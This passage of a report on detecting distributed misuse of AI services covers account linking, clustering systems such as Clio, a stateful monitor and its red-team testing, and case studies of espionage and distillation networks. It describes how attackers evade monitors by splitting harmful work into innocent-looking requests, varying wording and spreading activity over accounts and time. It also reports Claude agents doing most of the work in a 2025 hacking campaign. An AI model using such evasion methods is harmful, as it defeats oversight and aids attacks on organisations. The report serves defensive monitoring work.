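Suppose one such key carries 1,000 conversations a day and one customer uses it for Campaign C. Over 26 weeks, the fictitious screen would raise about 910 false flags on that key, with a standard deviation of 30. Even if it flagged 95% of the campaign, the 49 extra flags would be only 1.6 standard deviations above the expected number, which could easily happen by chance. An inventory would instead raise a false alarm, because it would combine harmless components from hundreds of unrelated people into an attack that none of them planned.

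The best remedy is to make the end user the unit. Anthropic suggests that businesses assign each user an ID, which they can include with their requests to help Anthropic trace violations more precisely. It asks them to *hash* the ID first, which turns it into a code that stays the same for each user but doesn't reveal who they are. However, including IDs is optional, and a dishonest business could invent a new one for every request.

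Resellers are less likely to cooperate. The relay that Anthropic found through a request about poxviruses had more than a dozen unrelated customers and strong reason to hide their identities. The operator can sometimes separate such customers by language, subject or writing style, but mistakes would split one person's work or combine several people's. A reseller can also spread one customer's requests over many accounts, which the operator would then need to link.

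When a key is stolen, the person using the account changes partway through its history. For about three weeks, ShinyHunters affiliates used an AI key that belonged to one of their targets and that they had stolen from the target's software vendors. According to Anthropic, they used it to break into a French retail chain, probe an online identity platform and continue an earlier attack on a non-profit. One member also worked on a shop for stolen payment-card data that posed as a French police site.

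The owner's earlier traffic can help detect a stolen key because it shows what normal use looks like. Suppose a thief adds 50 conversations a day to a key that normally carries 1,000, and the screen flags only 10% of the thief's conversations. The key usually has 35 false flags a week, with a standard deviation of about 6. In the first week, the thief adds another 35 flags, an excess of nearly six standard deviations for that key. The same 35 flags would be too few to notice among the service's 350,000.

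A sudden change can also be innocent. Hand gives the example of Christmas shopping, which makes many cardholders change their habits at the same time. To account for this, his group used *peer group analysis*, which finds accounts that behaved similarly in the past and checks whether an account still behaves like its peers. An AI operator could use the same method when a new model changes how all its customers work. If one software company's key starts being used to scan other organisations' networks while those of similar companies don't, the new model is unlikely to be the cause.

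The operator's response also has to target the person responsible for the misuse. If a customer's key was stolen, closing the account would punish the customer, while revoking the key would stop the thief and let the customer continue with a new one.

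## Can misuse spread over many accounts be found?

Judging whole accounts is no better than judging single conversations against Campaign B, because each of its 300 accounts holds only one conversation. Each account's inventory of attack components would stay nearly empty however long the operator kept it. The operator first has to work out which accounts belong together from what they share, such as a payment card, a network address, the timing of their activity or the content of their requests.

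### Sampling destroys links

An operator can see a link between two conversations only if it has both. A random sample includes each conversation with probability *f*, so it includes both conversations in a pair with probability *f*². Campaign B's 300 conversations form 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, of which the sample includes 44,850*f*² on average. The table also gives the chance that the sample includes at least 20 of the campaign's accounts, because many detection methods ignore small groups.

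| Sampling fraction | Conversations expected | Pairs expected | Chance of at least 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.2 | practically none |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | practically none |
| 5% | 15 | 112 | 12% |
| 10% | 30 | about 450 | 98% |
| 100% | 300 | 44,850 | 100% |

Sampling 10% of conversations instead of 0.2% gives the operator, on average, 50 times as many of the campaign's conversations and 2,500 times as many pairs of them. At 0.2%, the sample will usually contain one of the campaign's conversations or none.

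An operator can preserve links between accounts by sampling a feature they share, such as a network address, instead of individual conversations. If it picks 0.2% of addresses at random and keeps every conversation from each, two conversations from the same address have a 1 in 500 chance of both being kept. The chance would be 1 in 250,000 if it sampled conversations independently at the same rate. But the operator has to guess in advance which feature a campaign's accounts will share.

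Operators can do better by computing features that take little computation for all traffic and sampling only for full review. Suppose the operator stores a 100-byte fingerprint of each conversation, with coded versions of the payment method, the network address and any standard text in the prompt. For 10 million conversations a day, that takes 1 gigabyte. The operator could also store an *embedding* of each conversation, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning so that similar texts get similar lists. With 768 numbers per conversation, the day's embeddings would fill about 31 gigabytes, but storing them would still cost far less than carefully reading the conversations.

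Examining all traffic also produces accidental links. The fictitious service has 70 million conversations a week, which form about 2.45 quadrillion pairs. If one in a billion pairs of unrelated conversations matched by chance, there would be about 2.45 million accidental links, or 55 for every true link in Campaign B. Sampling doesn't improve this ratio, because it removes the same share of both.

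The campaign is distinctive because its links all fall among the same 300 conversations. If accidental links were independent, even three unrelated conversations that all matched each other would turn up less than once in ten thousand weeks. In practice, accidental links also cluster. Thirty students who ask about the same assignment from the same university network within the same hour look much like a coordinated campaign.

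### Accounts that act in lockstep

Social networks had to find coordinated accounts long before AI companies did. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook used against people who sold fake "likes" for Pages, the profiles of businesses and other organisations. Sellers could control only a limited number of accounts, so they used the same ones to like many customers' Pages.

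CopyCatch treats a group as suspicious if at least *n* users all liked the same *m* Pages, and the likes for each Page fell within a window of length 2Δ*t*. The windows for different Pages can be weeks apart. A user who misses some of the Pages still counts if they match at least a set share of them.

Requiring accounts to match on several Pages removes most coincidental matches. Suppose an ordinary user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of liking a particular popular Page within a given window, and that these chances are independent. On a network of a billion users, about 1,000 would match a two-Page pattern by chance. For a five-Page pattern, the expected number of users is 0.000001.

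No known method finds all such groups quickly, so CopyCatch starts from a guess and improves it in two alternating steps:

1. It keeps the set of Pages fixed and shifts each Page's time window to capture as many likes as possible from users in or near the group.
2. It keeps the times fixed and replaces a Page with another if the new one covers the same users and adds more likes.

Neither step can make the result worse, so the search eventually settles on a group. That group may be the best only among similar groups, which is one reason to run many searches in parallel.

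CopyCatch relies on the fact that a user can like a Page only once. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that people repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Their system, SynchroTrap, records each action as a user, a time and an object, for example the network address it came from or the account it targeted. Two users' actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. SynchroTrap then compares the two users over a longer period, such as a week:

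similarity = matched actions / (all actions of both users − matched actions).

If one account took 10 actions, another took 12, and 8 matched, their similarity is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8) = 0.57. The system groups similar accounts by *single linkage*, adding an account to a group if it is similar enough to any one member. It marks groups above a chosen size as malicious.

In one month at Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap found more than 2 million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns, or roughly 1,700 accounts per campaign. Security specialists inspected a random sample of the accounts and judged over 99% of them to be malicious. That figure shows how often the flags were correct, but not how many campaigns the system missed. The computation was heavy but feasible, taking a few hours on 200 machines for each day's data and about 15 hours for the weekly comparison.

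### How long the matching window should be

A short matching window removes most accidental matches, but it works only if the accounts act at the same time. Cao and colleagues suggest that Facebook's attackers had to do so because they rented machines for limited periods and had to meet their customers' deadlines.

Campaign B has no such deadline within the week, and its conversations arrive on average 34 minutes apart. Suppose all 300 share one detectable feature and occur at random times. Single linkage with a one-hour window would break the campaign into about 50 pieces averaging six conversations, because many of the gaps are longer than an hour. A four-hour window would usually keep the whole campaign in one group, but it would also produce about four times as many accidental matches.

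A more basic difficulty is that lockstep detection relies on accounts acting alike repeatedly. It is hard to find an innocent explanation for two accounts liking the same five Pages at the same five times. Each account in Campaign B acts only once, so two of its accounts look no more alike than any two users who happen to do the same thing at the same time once. The operator can only count the accounts that did something similar in the same period, which is also the evidence that space-time scan statistics use.

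Attackers can evade both systems by spreading out their actions over time, but the researchers respond that this slows them down. Beutel and colleagues describe CopyCatch as a rate limit on groups of users, and Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap caps the rate of malicious actions even for an attacker with unlimited accounts. A cap hurts sellers of fake likes, who are paid for volume, but it hardly affects someone who needs only 300 conversations and can wait.

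### Grouping conversations by meaning

Facebook's systems require an exact match on a Page or an address. AI logs also contain exact features, such as payment methods, but users can word the same request in countless ways. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an Anthropic system that groups conversations by meaning instead. Clio works in stages:

1. A model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out private details.
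2. Another program turns each summary into an embedding.
3. A standard method called *k-means* divides the embeddings into *k* clusters, placing each conversation in the cluster whose average is nearest.
4. A stronger model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster, along with similar ones from outside it, and writes a name and description.
5. The model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map.

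In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful topics. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the model being evasive about such topics, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

Clio has found coordinated misuse. In one large cluster, many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, and the company removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to generate sexually explicit role-play. Simple text matching would have missed several of these attempts.

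Clustering can also reveal errors in automated screening. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate the harmfulness of 500,000 random conversations, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers had flagged its conversations. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

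### How group-size limits hide small campaigns

Clio normally discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, because its description could reveal what one person or a small organisation was doing. The same rule would discard a small campaign. If the minimum were 20 accounts (an invented figure), a campaign with 19 would never appear, and one with 300 would usually be discarded at sampling fractions of 5% or less.

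Anthropic therefore switches off the size limits when it uses Clio for safety investigations. It also drops the final privacy check on the cluster descriptions and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. These changes make small groups easier to see but reduce some users' privacy, and access controls become the main protection.

Clustering hides small campaigns even without a formal minimum. Clio works on random samples, and the published runs on Claude traffic used between 25,000 and 2.3 million conversations. A sample of 1 million from the fictitious service's week would contain about four conversations from Campaign B. If all four landed in one cluster of 100, the average size in the researchers' cost example, the model that names the cluster would receive 50 summaries, about two of them from the campaign. It would probably name the cluster after the other 96 conversations.

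Running Clio on every conversation would capture enough of Campaign B to fill three clusters of its own, provided the campaign's conversations resembled each other. According to the paper, a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so covering 10 million a day would cost about $4,900 a day. Reviewing the results would be the harder problem, because a week's traffic would produce 700,000 clusters and an analyst would have to rely on automatic scores to decide which to open.

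Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they could show how large a coordinated campaign can get before Clio isolates it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Anthropic treats clusters as leads and takes no automatic action based on them alone.

### Linking requests as they arrive

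Clio groups conversations after they have taken place, which is too late to stop a fast attack. The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built for hacking campaigns links requests while users wait:

1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, based only on its own conversation.
2. **Embed.** The system computes an embedding of the request and its conversation.
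3. **Assign.** It compares the embedding with the average of each running cluster. If none is close enough, it opens a new cluster. Otherwise, the request joins the nearest one and shifts its average slightly. Each cluster stores its suspicious requests, with duplicates removed.
4. **Escalate.** If the request itself looks suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

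The rule for clusters adds up weak signals. It requires several earlier requests that each score above a minimum and together score above a threshold. For example, if the rule required three requests that each scored at least 0.3 and totaled at least 1.2, requests from three accounts scoring 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 would together trigger a closer look, although none would do so alone. The model is instructed to treat a pattern across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

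The method is fast because it keeps running clusters and compares each new request with those instead of with every stored conversation. With 1 million stored conversations in 10,000 clusters, each new request needs 10,000 comparisons instead of 1 million. Regrouping everything from scratch would take on the order of a trillion comparisons. In the tests, about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the ordinary monitor.

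The researchers hid 50 distributed attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
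| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At 100 to 1, the stateful monitor caught about 11 percentage points more campaigns at the same false positive rate, or caught the same number while refusing about half as many harmless conversations. The evidence is modest, since 11 points is only five or six of the 50 attacks. The researchers repeated the test with five different harmless backgrounds, but used the same 50 attacks each time. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and a stronger model might improve either.

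Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows when the harmless background is very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the tests at 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 used different false positive rates.

Crowding is one likely reason for the narrowing. Suppose the final model receives the ten most suspicious earlier requests in a cluster, and 1 harmless request in 200 looks more suspicious than the campaign's requests. A cluster with 400 harmless requests would then have two that rank above the campaign's, while a cluster with 4,000 would have 20, enough to fill all ten places and keep the model from seeing any of the campaign's earlier requests.

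Real traffic is far more diluted than either test. In the week of Campaign B, the fictitious service has about 230,000 conversations for each one in the campaign, over 2,000 times as many as in the harsher test. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the service would refuse about 147,000 harmless conversations a day. An operator could still use the method offline, or only on traffic that a screen has already narrowed to one subject, such as computer security.

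### What two months of attacks revealed

Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it, using 1,159 user identities. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter related requests over neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster held enough evidence. In response, the researchers had the monitor check a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the clusters' memory too long and caused false alarms, which the researchers reduced by removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious entries.

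The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak try many variants, often from several accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but additional activity within a single conversation stopped improving detection after the first few thousand tokens.

These results favour the defender in one respect, because the testers made more than 100,000 attempts and so left a great deal of related material in the monitor's memory. An attacker who prepares elsewhere and sends only the necessary requests would leave much less. Brown and colleagues conclude that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

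### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts against roughly 30 organisations, a handful of which succeeded. The operators' software broke each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

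According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several a second, which is faster than any human could. A campaign can therefore be detected by its volume and speed even if it disguises the content of every request. Campaign B would not be detected this way, because it produces only about 43 conversations a day across 300 accounts.

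After the detection, investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. The company has not published the number of accounts or how long the operation had run before mid-September, so outsiders cannot work out the detection delay. It later said it was developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations.

### Account networks that copy models

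*Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy a model without permission. Copying a model this way requires a huge number of answers, so the competitor has to spread its requests over many accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies. A typical prompt, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst, looked harmless by itself. The pattern became clear only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts attributed to DeepSeek also had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, which is the kind of evidence that lockstep detection uses.

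By September 2026, the numbers were much larger. The table gives Anthropic's figures for five companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Period | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | not stated |
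| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 1,500 |

Traffic per account varied widely. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day at the campaign's peak. Moonshot, which secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, relayed almost 300,000 of them in ten days through its 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, so its volume alone would have been no reason to flag it.

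Even a small sample would contain many links from a campaign of this size. At *f* = 0.2%, the sample would include about 600 of Moonshot's 300,000 requests, which form about 180,000 pairs. Campaign B is a thousand times smaller, so the sample would contain an average of only 0.2 pairs from it. Anthropic's success against distillation is therefore weak evidence that it could find a campaign of a few hundred conversations.

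Finding a network does not stop it for long if the operator has accounts in reserve. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse.

Shared infrastructure can also link unrelated users. Distillers often buy access from proxy services that resell it to many customers. Anthropic reported in February that one such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared address or payment card may therefore show only that two accounts have the same supplier. To tell the campaigns apart, the operator also has to compare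 what the accounts ask for.

Some links are outside the company's logs. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people on dating apps in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. The studio used other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and to create profile pictures. Even if a provider examined all of its own traffic, it could see only its part of the operation, so Anthropic shared its findings with the others.

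## How should a fixed review budget be divided?

Reading random conversations, following accounts and checking a screen's flags all draw on the same 20,000 full reviews a day. Each suits a different kind of campaign, so the operator has to decide how to divide the budget among them.

### Four designs compared

Suppose the operator chooses one of these designs:

1. **Random conversations.** Reviewers read 0.2% of each day's conversations.
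2. **Fresh accounts.** Each day, reviewers draw 4,000 accounts and read that day's conversations from them.
3. **A fixed panel.** Reviewers follow the same 4,000 accounts for half a year.
4. **A weak screen.** A cheap test runs on all traffic, and reviewers read whatever it flags.

The screen flags only 20% of harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about 10,000 a day, and reviewing them takes up half the budget. The last row of the table assumes that harmful conversations look no different from harmless ones, so the screen flags 0.1% of both.

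The table gives the chance that enough of a campaign reaches reviewers, using the detection formulas from earlier sections.

| Design | A, one piece needed | B, one piece | C, one piece | A, five pieces | B, five pieces | C, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 1 in 13 million |
| Fresh accounts | 0.2% | 45% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.04% | 1 in 13 million |
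| Fixed panel | 0.2% | 45% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Weak screen | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| Screen with no signal | 26% | 26% | 5% | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 400 million |

The weak screen misses four out of five harmful conversations but still does far better than any of the samples. Each harmful conversation has a 20% chance of review, a hundred times the chance in a random sample. The screen can be slow, though. The fifth flag from Campaign C comes after 25 conversations on average, which takes about 12 weeks.

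If the screen has no signal, the conversations it flags are a random sample of 10,000. If the operator then uses the other 10,000 reviews on random conversations, its chances of detection return to those in the first row, and the only loss is the computation used to run the screen.

A screen can help even if it misses most harmful conversations. One that flagged only 1% of them would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one from Campaign A. If reviewers needed five conversations from the same campaign, the screen would have to flag about 3% of the harmful conversations in Campaigns A and B, and 17% in Campaign C, to have a 95% chance of finding enough.

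Veterinary researchers have found a similar advantage for broad coverage. Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, calculate the chance of detecting a new disease in time as

surveillance sensitivity = share of population covered × share of time covered × sensitivity of the test.

In one of their examples, a weekly survey samples 100 of 233,770 poultry barns and tests 30 birds in each. Testing detects 95% of infected flocks in the sampled barns, but the survey covers only 0.043% of all barns. Because an outbreak has to be found within five days, a weekly survey covers only 71% of the time. The overall sensitivity is 0.029%, and the survey requires about 12,000 laboratory samples a month. Farmers who watch their own cattle and call a vet recognise only 63% of foot-and-mouth outbreaks, but they watch nearly all the herds nearly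 all the time, so their overall sensitivity is 61%. These figures are based on the impressions of the researchers and local vets, not on measurements.

### What the screen's advantage depends on

The table assumes that the screen's misses are independent. If the screen missed every conversation in four campaigns out of five, it would catch only 20% of campaigns, and reviewing random conversations would work better against Campaigns A and B when one piece is enough.

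Some evidence suggests that real misses are not independent. At modest false positive rates, the ordinary monitor that Brown and colleagues tested caught about 20% of distributed attacks, even though refusing a single harmful request counted as catching the attack. If an attack contained ten such requests and the monitor's misses were independent, its sensitivity per request would be only about 2%. Either the monitor detects very little in each request, or it repeatedly misses the same attacks. An operator should therefore measure how many whole test campaigns its screen catches, instead of calculating this from the screen's sensitivity to single conversations.

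The number of flags also has to fit the review budget. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that review capacity determines the false positive rate an operator can accept. For the fictitious service, the limit is 0.2%. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, reviewers could read only 40% of the 50,000 daily flags, and a harmful conversation's chance of review would fall from 20% to 8%. The chance of reading at least one piece of Campaign C would still be 99%, but the chance of reading at least five would be 40%. Some screens can't meet the 0.2% limit at any threshold, such as one that gives its highest score to 1% of harmless conversations.

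Finally, reviewers have to connect the five pieces. This is easy for Campaign C, because all its flags come from one account and software can show them together. Campaign B's flags are harder to connect because they come from about 60 accounts and are mixed in with 70,000 false flags.

Looking at groups of accounts doesn't help if harmless groups behave exactly like a real campaign. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) proves that if such a harmless group appears in a week with probability *π*, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share *α* of weeks, its chance of detecting the real campaign is at most *α*/*π*. If a harmless lookalike appears in half of all weeks and false alarms are limited to 5% of weeks, that chance is at most 10%.

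### Following up a first finding

The operator doesn't have to fix the whole sample in advance. Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, developed a method for things that are rare but occur close together, such as endangered birds. It works as follows:

1. The surveyor draws a random initial sample.
2. If a unit meets a set condition, such as containing at least one bird, the surveyor adds its neighbours.
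3. The surveyor does the same for every added unit that meets the condition, and stops when no new ones do.

In Thompson's illustration, an initial sample of 10 of the 400 squares on a map grew to 45 squares. Neighbours can also be units with a social or institutional link. On an AI service, they could be other conversations from the same account or other accounts that use the same payment card.

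Following up helps most when reviewers need several pieces. If one piece leads a reviewer to open the rest of the account, the chance of collecting five pieces equals the chance of sampling one, which is 45% for Campaign A and 10% for Campaign C. Campaign B benefits only if its accounts share a link that the operator records.

The share of the review budget used on false leads depends on how often harmless conversations look odd. If 1 in 1,000 does, reviewers follow 20 false leads a day. For each lead, they read a week of the account's conversations, 35 on average, which adds up to 700 reviews, or 3.5% of the budget. If 1 in 100 looks odd, false leads use 35% of the budget.

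Following up on linked conversations also distorts estimates of prevalence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations are misuse, all linked to each other, and reviewers draw 10 at random. They have about an 18% chance of drawing at least one of the 20. When they do, they read the rest of the 20 as well, and about 70% of what they read is misuse. If they use the share of misuse in what they read as their estimate, it averages about 13% across all possible draws, although the true rate is 2%.

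Thompson's simplest correction replaces the value of each unit in the initial sample with the average of its *network*, the linked group of units that all meet the condition. Neighbours that don't meet the condition count only if they were in the initial sample. For one rare and tightly clustered population, where 9 of 400 squares contained 189 objects, Thompson's method with a related correction was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as a random sample of the same expected size.

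Those gains don't carry over to counting misuse, so following up is useful mainly for finding cases. In Thompson's example, one square held 86 objects and another in the same cluster held only 1, so averaging removed a lot of chance variation. If every conversation in a network simply counts as misuse, the average is always 1, and the extra reading doesn't make the simplest correction more precise.

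### Contact tracing

Health officials follow links in a similar way when they trace infections. In *forward tracing*, they look for people a known patient may have infected, and in *backward tracing*, they look for the person or event that infected the patient. *The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice*, which describes a Dutch pilot, explains that officials then trace forward from that source to find other chains of infection.

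Tracing a case back to its source is productive when a few sources cause most of the cases. Suppose ten resellers supply fraudulent AI accounts, nine of them with 2 accounts each and one with 100. The average reseller has about 12 accounts. But a fraudulent account found at random probably came from the large reseller, and on average the reseller behind such an account has about 85. An operator that traces the account to its reseller and then looks for the reseller's other accounts will usually find many more.

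Backward tracing requires a longer record than forward tracing. According to *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission*, forward tracing of COVID-19 often starts two days before the patient's symptoms, while Japan collected 14 days of contacts to trace backward. *Contact tracing & super-spreaders in the branching-process model* concludes that neither direction is adequate alone when some people infect many others, and that the tracing period has to be long enough to include the infector. On an AI service, log retention limits how far back reviewers can trace. Resellers also have unrelated customers, so a shared supplier justifies reading an account but not closing it.

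### Temporary increases

An operator can also direct more reviews to one part of its traffic before finding any misuse there. Tamkin and colleagues describe how, in the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic selected conversations about American politics and ran its clustering system, Clio, on them. Staff reviewed the clusters and looked more closely at some. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material. The company also used Clio to look for unexpected misuse around the launch of a new capability.

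Suppose the fictitious service launches a feature that accounts for 2% of conversations, and the operator moves half of its random reviews there. The operator then reviews about 5% of the feature's conversations, and a campaign like A that uses the feature is almost certain to appear in the sample. If the campaign uses the rest of the service, its chance of appearing falls from 45% to 26%. The move is worthwhile if more than about a quarter of such campaigns use the new feature.

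A tip from outside can narrow the search much further. If a company reports an attack and names a server that the attackers used, the operator can search all stored traffic for that name, and reviewers need to read only the matches.

### Sentinel surveillance

In *sentinel surveillance*, health authorities watch a few chosen sites closely instead of collecting a little information from everywhere. *The Past, Present, and Future of Public Health Surveillance* gives the example of influenza clinics that take a swab from every patient to identify the type of virus, which would be impossible for the whole population. An AI company could similarly read a large share of the traffic from a few chosen access routes or consenting business customers.

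The choice of sites can greatly affect the chance of detection. Cameron and colleagues compare two ways to place ten sentinel cattle herds in a country with 1,020 farms, 20 of them in a border zone where a disease usually enters. Random placement gives a 0.93% chance of detecting the first outbreak in time. Placing five of the herds in the border zone raises this to 22%, assuming that ten out of eleven outbreaks start there. If each border farm were only ten times as likely as a farm elsewhere to have the first outbreak, the chance would be about 4%.

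Sentinel sites are better for following trends than for finding rare events. *Strengthening New Vaccine Introduction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* warns that a group of hospitals may see too few patients to detect a rare vaccine side effect. Sites can also reach capacity. According to *Utility of sentinel surveillance as an early warning system for emerging pathogens*, a system in Puerto Rico that cost about $700,000 a year never recorded more than 53 COVID cases a week during the Omicron wave, so it could not show how large the wave was. On an AI service, reviewing one access route thoroughly would reveal nothing about a campaign that used another.

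### Why checks should be unpredictable

People may adapt to a fixed rule. If reviewers open only the busiest accounts, anyone misusing the system who learns this has a reason to use it less. Game theorists study this as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who gains by breaking a rule. With any fixed plan, the offender could learn when or where it is safe to act, so the inspector has to choose inspections at random.

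*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a simple version. An offence brings a gain *g*, and an inspection imposes a penalty *p* on the offender. If inspections happen with probability *y*, the offence is worth *g* − *yp* on average. It stops being worthwhile when

*y* = *g*/*p*.

If a campaign is worth $1,000 to the person running it and getting caught would cost them $5,000, a 20% chance of inspection is enough to reduce their expected gain to zero.

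By the same arithmetic, a small random sample deters little. With 20,000 random reviews a day, Campaign A has a 45% chance of detection, so the penalty must be more than about twice what the campaign is worth to deter it. For Campaign C, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain, and for a single harmful conversation, 500 times. Losing an account is a small penalty if another one is ready. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, no rate of inspection deters the offence, and the operator can only find and stop it.

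von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, considers an inspector with *m* inspections to spread over *n* periods. If getting caught ends the violations but brings no further penalty, every choice of *m* periods should be equally likely. With two inspections in ten weeks, the chance of an inspection in the first week is therefore *m*/*n*, or 20%. The inspector doesn't need to know whether earlier violations succeeded, because the best probabilities are the same either way.

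Announcing the plan can make it work better. If the inspector commits to these probabilities, the other player in von Stengel's model obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes breaking them. An AI company could publish the share of traffic it reviews at random without revealing which conversations it draws. However, the model assumes that the other player can see past inspections, while AI users mostly learn about reviews only when the company closes an account.

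Field experiments support unpredictable checks. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes one run with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan, as part of a campaign against drunk driving. Some police stations always set up their checkpoint at the best location, while others rotated it at random among the best three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, but fixed ones had no significant effect. The number of drunk drivers caught per night fell over time at the fixed checkpoints but stayed steady at the rotating ones.

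More frequent checks are not always better. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) studied inspections of Chilean vendors who sold fish illegally. Unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones, but very frequent visits backfired because vendors learned faster how to cheat.

### How large the random share might be

The best way to divide the budget depends partly on what people already expect. Banerjee and colleagues used their results to model how police should divide 20 checkpoints. For a new campaign, the model placed 12 of the 20 (60%) away from the main road, because drivers did not expect checks there. Once drivers knew the police's strategy, that share fell to 10%. Police still needed those checks because drivers would otherwise switch to roads they knew to be unwatched.

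The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, separately from the returns it selects for risk. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used data from the random audits to simulate different audit policies, each with 600 audits a year.

| Selection of audits | Tax recovered | Average error in estimated underpayment |
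|---|---|---|
| All by predicted risk | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| 10% at random, the rest by risk | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

A 10% random share reduced the error by more than half and recovered about 5% less tax, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But tax errors are common. Nearly half of the random audits led to a correction of at least $200, whereas a daily sample of 2,000 random conversations on the fictitious service would contain a case of misuse only about once in 50 days.

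In the fictitious service, random reviews displace flagged ones only when the two together exceed the budget. With 10,000 flags a day, half of the reviews can be random and reviewers can still read every flagged conversation. The next table uses a false positive rate of 0.5%, at which flags alone exceed the budget, so every random review displaces a flagged one. Reviewers draw the random share from unflagged conversations.

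| Random share of reviews | Campaign C, screen flags 20%, one piece needed | Campaign C, screen flags 20%, five pieces needed | Campaign A, screen flags nothing, one piece needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 40% | 0% |
| 10% | 98% | 32% | 6% |
| 25% | 96% | 20% | 14% |
| 50% | 89% | 6% | 26% |

Spending 10% of the review budget on a random sample reduces detection very little when reviewers need only one piece of a campaign, but noticeably more when they need five. In return, it gives the operator a small chance of finding campaigns the screen never flags. The random share should be larger if the operator has reason to think the screen misses whole kinds of misuse. The 10% figure also appears in the police and tax studies, but those studies addressed different problems, so the agreement is weak evidence that 10% suits AI logs.

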